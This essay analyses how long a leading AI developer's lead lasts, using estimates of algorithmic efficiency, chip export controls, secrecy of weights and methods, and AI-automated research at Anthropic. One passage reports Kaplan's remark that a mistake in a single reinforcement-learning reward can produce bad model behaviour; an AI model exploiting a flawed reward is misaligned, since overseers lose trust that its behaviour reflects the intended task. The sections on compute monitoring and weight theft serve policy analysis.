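Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated g with the method behind Epoch AI's index. They first measured the effect of compute alone, using three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta had trained the models in each family in the same way but with different amounts of compute. Ability rose by 0.168 for each unit of ln(compute). They then found that better algorithms had added 0.297 a year to the ability of the best models, beyond what extra compute could explain, so g is e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

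With g = 6 and k = 10, the rival needs 2.30 ÷ 1.79, or about 1.3 years, if it gets every improvement as soon as anyone does. If it finds or learns of improvements half as fast on a log scale, its efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year (the square root of 6), and it needs 2.6 years.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Rival with 10 times less compute | Rival with 100 times less compute |
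|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 6-fold, but the rival progresses at half the rate | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 20-fold | 9 months | 1.5 years |

The value of g is very uncertain. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) takes the threefold figure from an earlier estimate, and Ho and colleagues get the twentyfold figure from the Llama 3.1 family alone. Their full range is 1 to 50. If g is 50, a rival with a tenth of the compute needs seven months to catch up, and if g is 1, it never does.

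The formula also assumes that the rival starts with methods as good as the leader's and never gets more chips. If its methods are a third as efficient, k is 30 and the answer rises from 1.3 to 1.9 years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives 4.1-fold a year as the trend in training compute for notable models. If the rival's compute grows at that rate and its methods match the leader's, the answer falls from 1.3 years to about nine months.

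The leader also improves during this time. If both sides get every improvement and neither adds chips, the leader is still ten times ahead after 1.3 years. If the rival improves at half the leader's rate, it takes 2.6 years to reach the leader's old level. By then the leader's methods are a hundred times more efficient, so its lead has grown from tenfold to a hundredfold.

A rival whose chips and methods both improve as fast as the leader's stays the same number of months behind. On Ho and colleagues' scale, ten times more compute adds 0.39 units, and the best models gain 0.55 units a year, so a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about eight months behind. Epoch AI measured a gap of about seven months between Chinese and American models. The two figures may agree by coincidence, since companies mostly keep their training compute secret and some followers have used distillation.

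### Wider access and the leader's advantage

Cheaper training helps other developers match a leader's existing abilities, but the leader can still stay ahead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. For example, training a program to classify 93 per cent of the images in a standard test correctly cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model. This helps the biggest spenders too, so they tend to reach each new ability first.

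Which effect matters more depends on what people want to do with the model. In algorithmic trading, where profit comes from beating other traders, a small advantage can be worth a great deal. Other tasks have a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leader gains almost nothing by improving its program further, and everybody else catches up. Breaking a particular cipher probably has a ceiling too, because a government that can already read a rival's messages has little use for a better model.

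The risk of misuse depends on who has access to dangerous capabilities. A model that can help design a biological weapon is dangerous even if the leader's latest model is far ahead of it. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders use their advantage for defence, for example by finding flaws in software before weaker models can exploit them. Leaders would then have until those models catch up to get the flaws fixed. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this would work as well in biology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

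### Do new methods need a lot of compute?

Chip controls, such as American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, raise k by leaving a rival with less compute for training. They also slow reinvention if researchers need many chips to discover new methods.

Barnett looked up how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 methods behind two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that the amounts were often tiny. The experiments that introduced the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips. That is less than a millionth of the 10²⁶ operations that some American laws use to define a frontier model. Researchers limited to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips could still have developed about half of the 36 methods. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress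 in rival states.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. As Barnett acknowledges, published papers omit most failed experiments and often the later tests of whether a method still helps in a much larger model. The sample also excludes closed models and everything after initial training. The compute behind a new method rose about 2.5-fold a year, and if the trends continue, the median method in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. A country cut off from new chips might therefore be unable to make the next discoveries, even if it could have made those of the past decade.

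A discovery that took few resources to make may still be worth less to a developer with few chips. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with individual improvements removed to see how much compute each one saved. Most saved less than half, and together they made training less than ten times more efficient, while an earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to improvements that help more as compute grows. To reach a modest level of accuracy, for example, a transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the older design it replaced, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also finds that the most effective advances tend to depend on compute.

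If this is right, g is lower for the rival than for the leader, whereas Ho and colleagues assumed that an improvement helps equally at every scale. But the models in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments had at most 29 million parameters, so their largest figures are extrapolations. The handicap may also be modest for a serious rival. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If the benefit grows steadily between those points and the leader trains at 10²⁵, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute gets a factor of about 3.1, while a university with a hundred-thousandth of it gets only 1.1.

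A rival also has to run many experiments, most of which fail. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, which he takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under this equation, a rival with equally good researchers but a tenth of the research compute progresses at about 35 per cent of the leader's rate. In the earlier example, it would need 3.6 years instead of 1.3. The half-rate case corresponds to a rival with about a fifth of the leader's research compute. So chip controls could slow reinvention considerably even if each discovery takes little compute. The exponents are guesses, though, and the equation leaves out whatever the rival learns from other people's papers.

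Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in AI ability in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his post, adds his prediction that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in a single run. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. Limiting the size of a single training run would therefore slow a rival much less than limiting its total supply of chips.

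Outsiders assumed that Anthropic used more compute than it did, so they also overestimated k. If their figure was three times too high, they overestimated a rival's catch-up time by about seven months at g = 6.

### What secrecy can protect

Leading AI companies act as if their methods are worth hiding. In 2019 OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2, but in 2023 it revealed almost none of this about GPT-4. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how fast its research was going. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic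 co-founder, also accepted that revealing the company's training compute put it at some competitive disadvantage.

The best argument for secrecy is that rivals have caught up quickly partly because they could read so much published research. Barnett lists 17 methods used in DeepSeek-V3, of which DeepSeek had developed only five. Without access to the other 12, it would have had to reinvent them or find substitutes. If secrecy halves a rival's rate of progress, it adds 1.3 years to the catch-up time in the example, and the leader's advantage keeps growing while the secrecy holds. A leader that also guarded its weights might then gain a lead that no rival could close.

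DeepSeek's R1 came out four months after the preview of o1, although OpenAI had published little about o1's training. If half of all new methods take only a few chips to discover, many groups could discover them. Pilz and colleagues add that methods now spread mainly through employees who change companies, which protection against hackers doesn't prevent. A rival also doesn't need the leader's exact method if another one works as well.

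Both arguments are partly right, because a company has several kinds of secret. Its weights are the easiest to define. A rival won't arrive at the same billions of numbers independently, but it can train a different model that is just as good. Protecting the weights therefore gains the leader only the time a rival needs to catch up. In the example that is 1.3 years, whereas a thief could run the model the same day.

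A method may fit on one page, so an employee can remember it and someone elsewhere can think of it independently. Practical know-how is harder to pass on. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, and that intensive training can turn a mistake in even one reward into bad behaviour. A rival that understood reinforcement learning perfectly would still have to build and debug thousands of its own environments. The Gillis make a similar argument about fighter aircraft. Claude Fable 5's failure to match SDPO's results, even when it had the paper, is also consistent with this.

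Anthropic's record may show how long know-how takes to acquire. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused both changes, Anthropic needed about a year longer to get the full benefit, even though OpenAI's o1 was widely known and DeepSeek had published a recipe. The data are sparse, and the two changes may have had different causes.

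*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) describes Plan A, a proposal to make algorithmic progress public and rely on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to use it. backslashN thinks Anthropic's disclosure is very bad news for such plans, because unmonitored clusters may already be big enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. He guessed that Fable 5 may have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that methods developed since would reduce that only to about 10²⁶. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, the same model would take 10²⁵ operations 1.3 years later, so the monitors would have to watch ever smaller clusters.

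### When AI does the research

AI models now do some of the work of improving AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold.

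AI that speeds up AI research could lengthen leads if the gains compound, with better models making research faster and so producing still better models. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if they do, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson explains the condition with a ratio, r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose better algorithms raise research effort by 10 per cent. If r is above 1, the extra effort improves the algorithms by more than 10 per cent and progress keeps accelerating, but if r is below 1, each round adds less than the one before.

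Estimates of r from past data may be too high, because companies were adding chips while they improved their methods, and some methods work better with more chips. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company's new methods seem 3.3 times better than last year's when compared at this year's scale, but only 2.5 times better at last year's scale. He thinks the error is small, since companies probably compare their methods every few months.

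Compounding can widen the efficiency gap between a leader and a follower without adding months to the lead. A follower that has the same resources and goes through the same stages four months later will speed up at the same stage the leader did, so it will stay four months behind. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, four months amount to a 1.8-fold difference. If it improves 36-fold a year, which is twice the logarithmic rate, they amount to a 3.3-fold difference. If progress keeps accelerating, the leader may be able to do something during those months that its rival can't undo.

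The lead does grow in months if the follower has fewer chips, because AI researchers need chips to run on. When people do the research, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute can still hire as many researchers, and in the model Tadepalli uses it progresses at 35 per cent of the leader's rate. If AI does all the research, the rival also has a tenth of the labour, and its rate falls to 10 per cent. This comparison assumes that the rival's AI researchers are as good as the leader's and that the rival learns nothing from anyone else. It also ignores the advantage of working on easier problems the leader has already solved. Still, it suggests that chips will matter more to reinvention as AI does more of the research.

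Automated research could also shorten leads. A rival could set thousands of agents to work on a problem that it knows somebody has solved, and keep them going long after people would have given up. It would need enough chips to test the agents' ideas, and models nearly as good as the leader's. Open-weight models may be good enough, since they are only months behind. The agents must also be able to find the methods, and the poor results in Epoch AI's test suggest that rediscovery was not yet easy.

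A leading AI company can keep its best model for doing research to itself by not releasing it. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's strongest internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's version of Epoch AI's index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best model it had released. Rivals can't rent or distil an unreleased model. Stealing its weights would therefore do more damage than weight theft used to, because the thief would get a model that can do research as well as a product.

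How long Anthropic's lead is likely to last depends partly on what caused its acceleration. If METR is right that most of the acceleration came from AI, other companies should speed up when their models become as good. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had reason to expand its research compute at the same time, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. In that case the advantage depends more on chips, and a poorer rival can't gain it by waiting for better models. nostalgebraist doubts that compounding explains the acceleration at all, and suspects that Anthropic was catching up with something OpenAI had done a year earlier.

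Leaders can also decide not to use all of their advantage. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and work on alignment and on securing its weights. He has also suggested waiting some days before using a new internal model for AI research, so that people can test it first. A six-week delay would use up about a third of a four-month lead.
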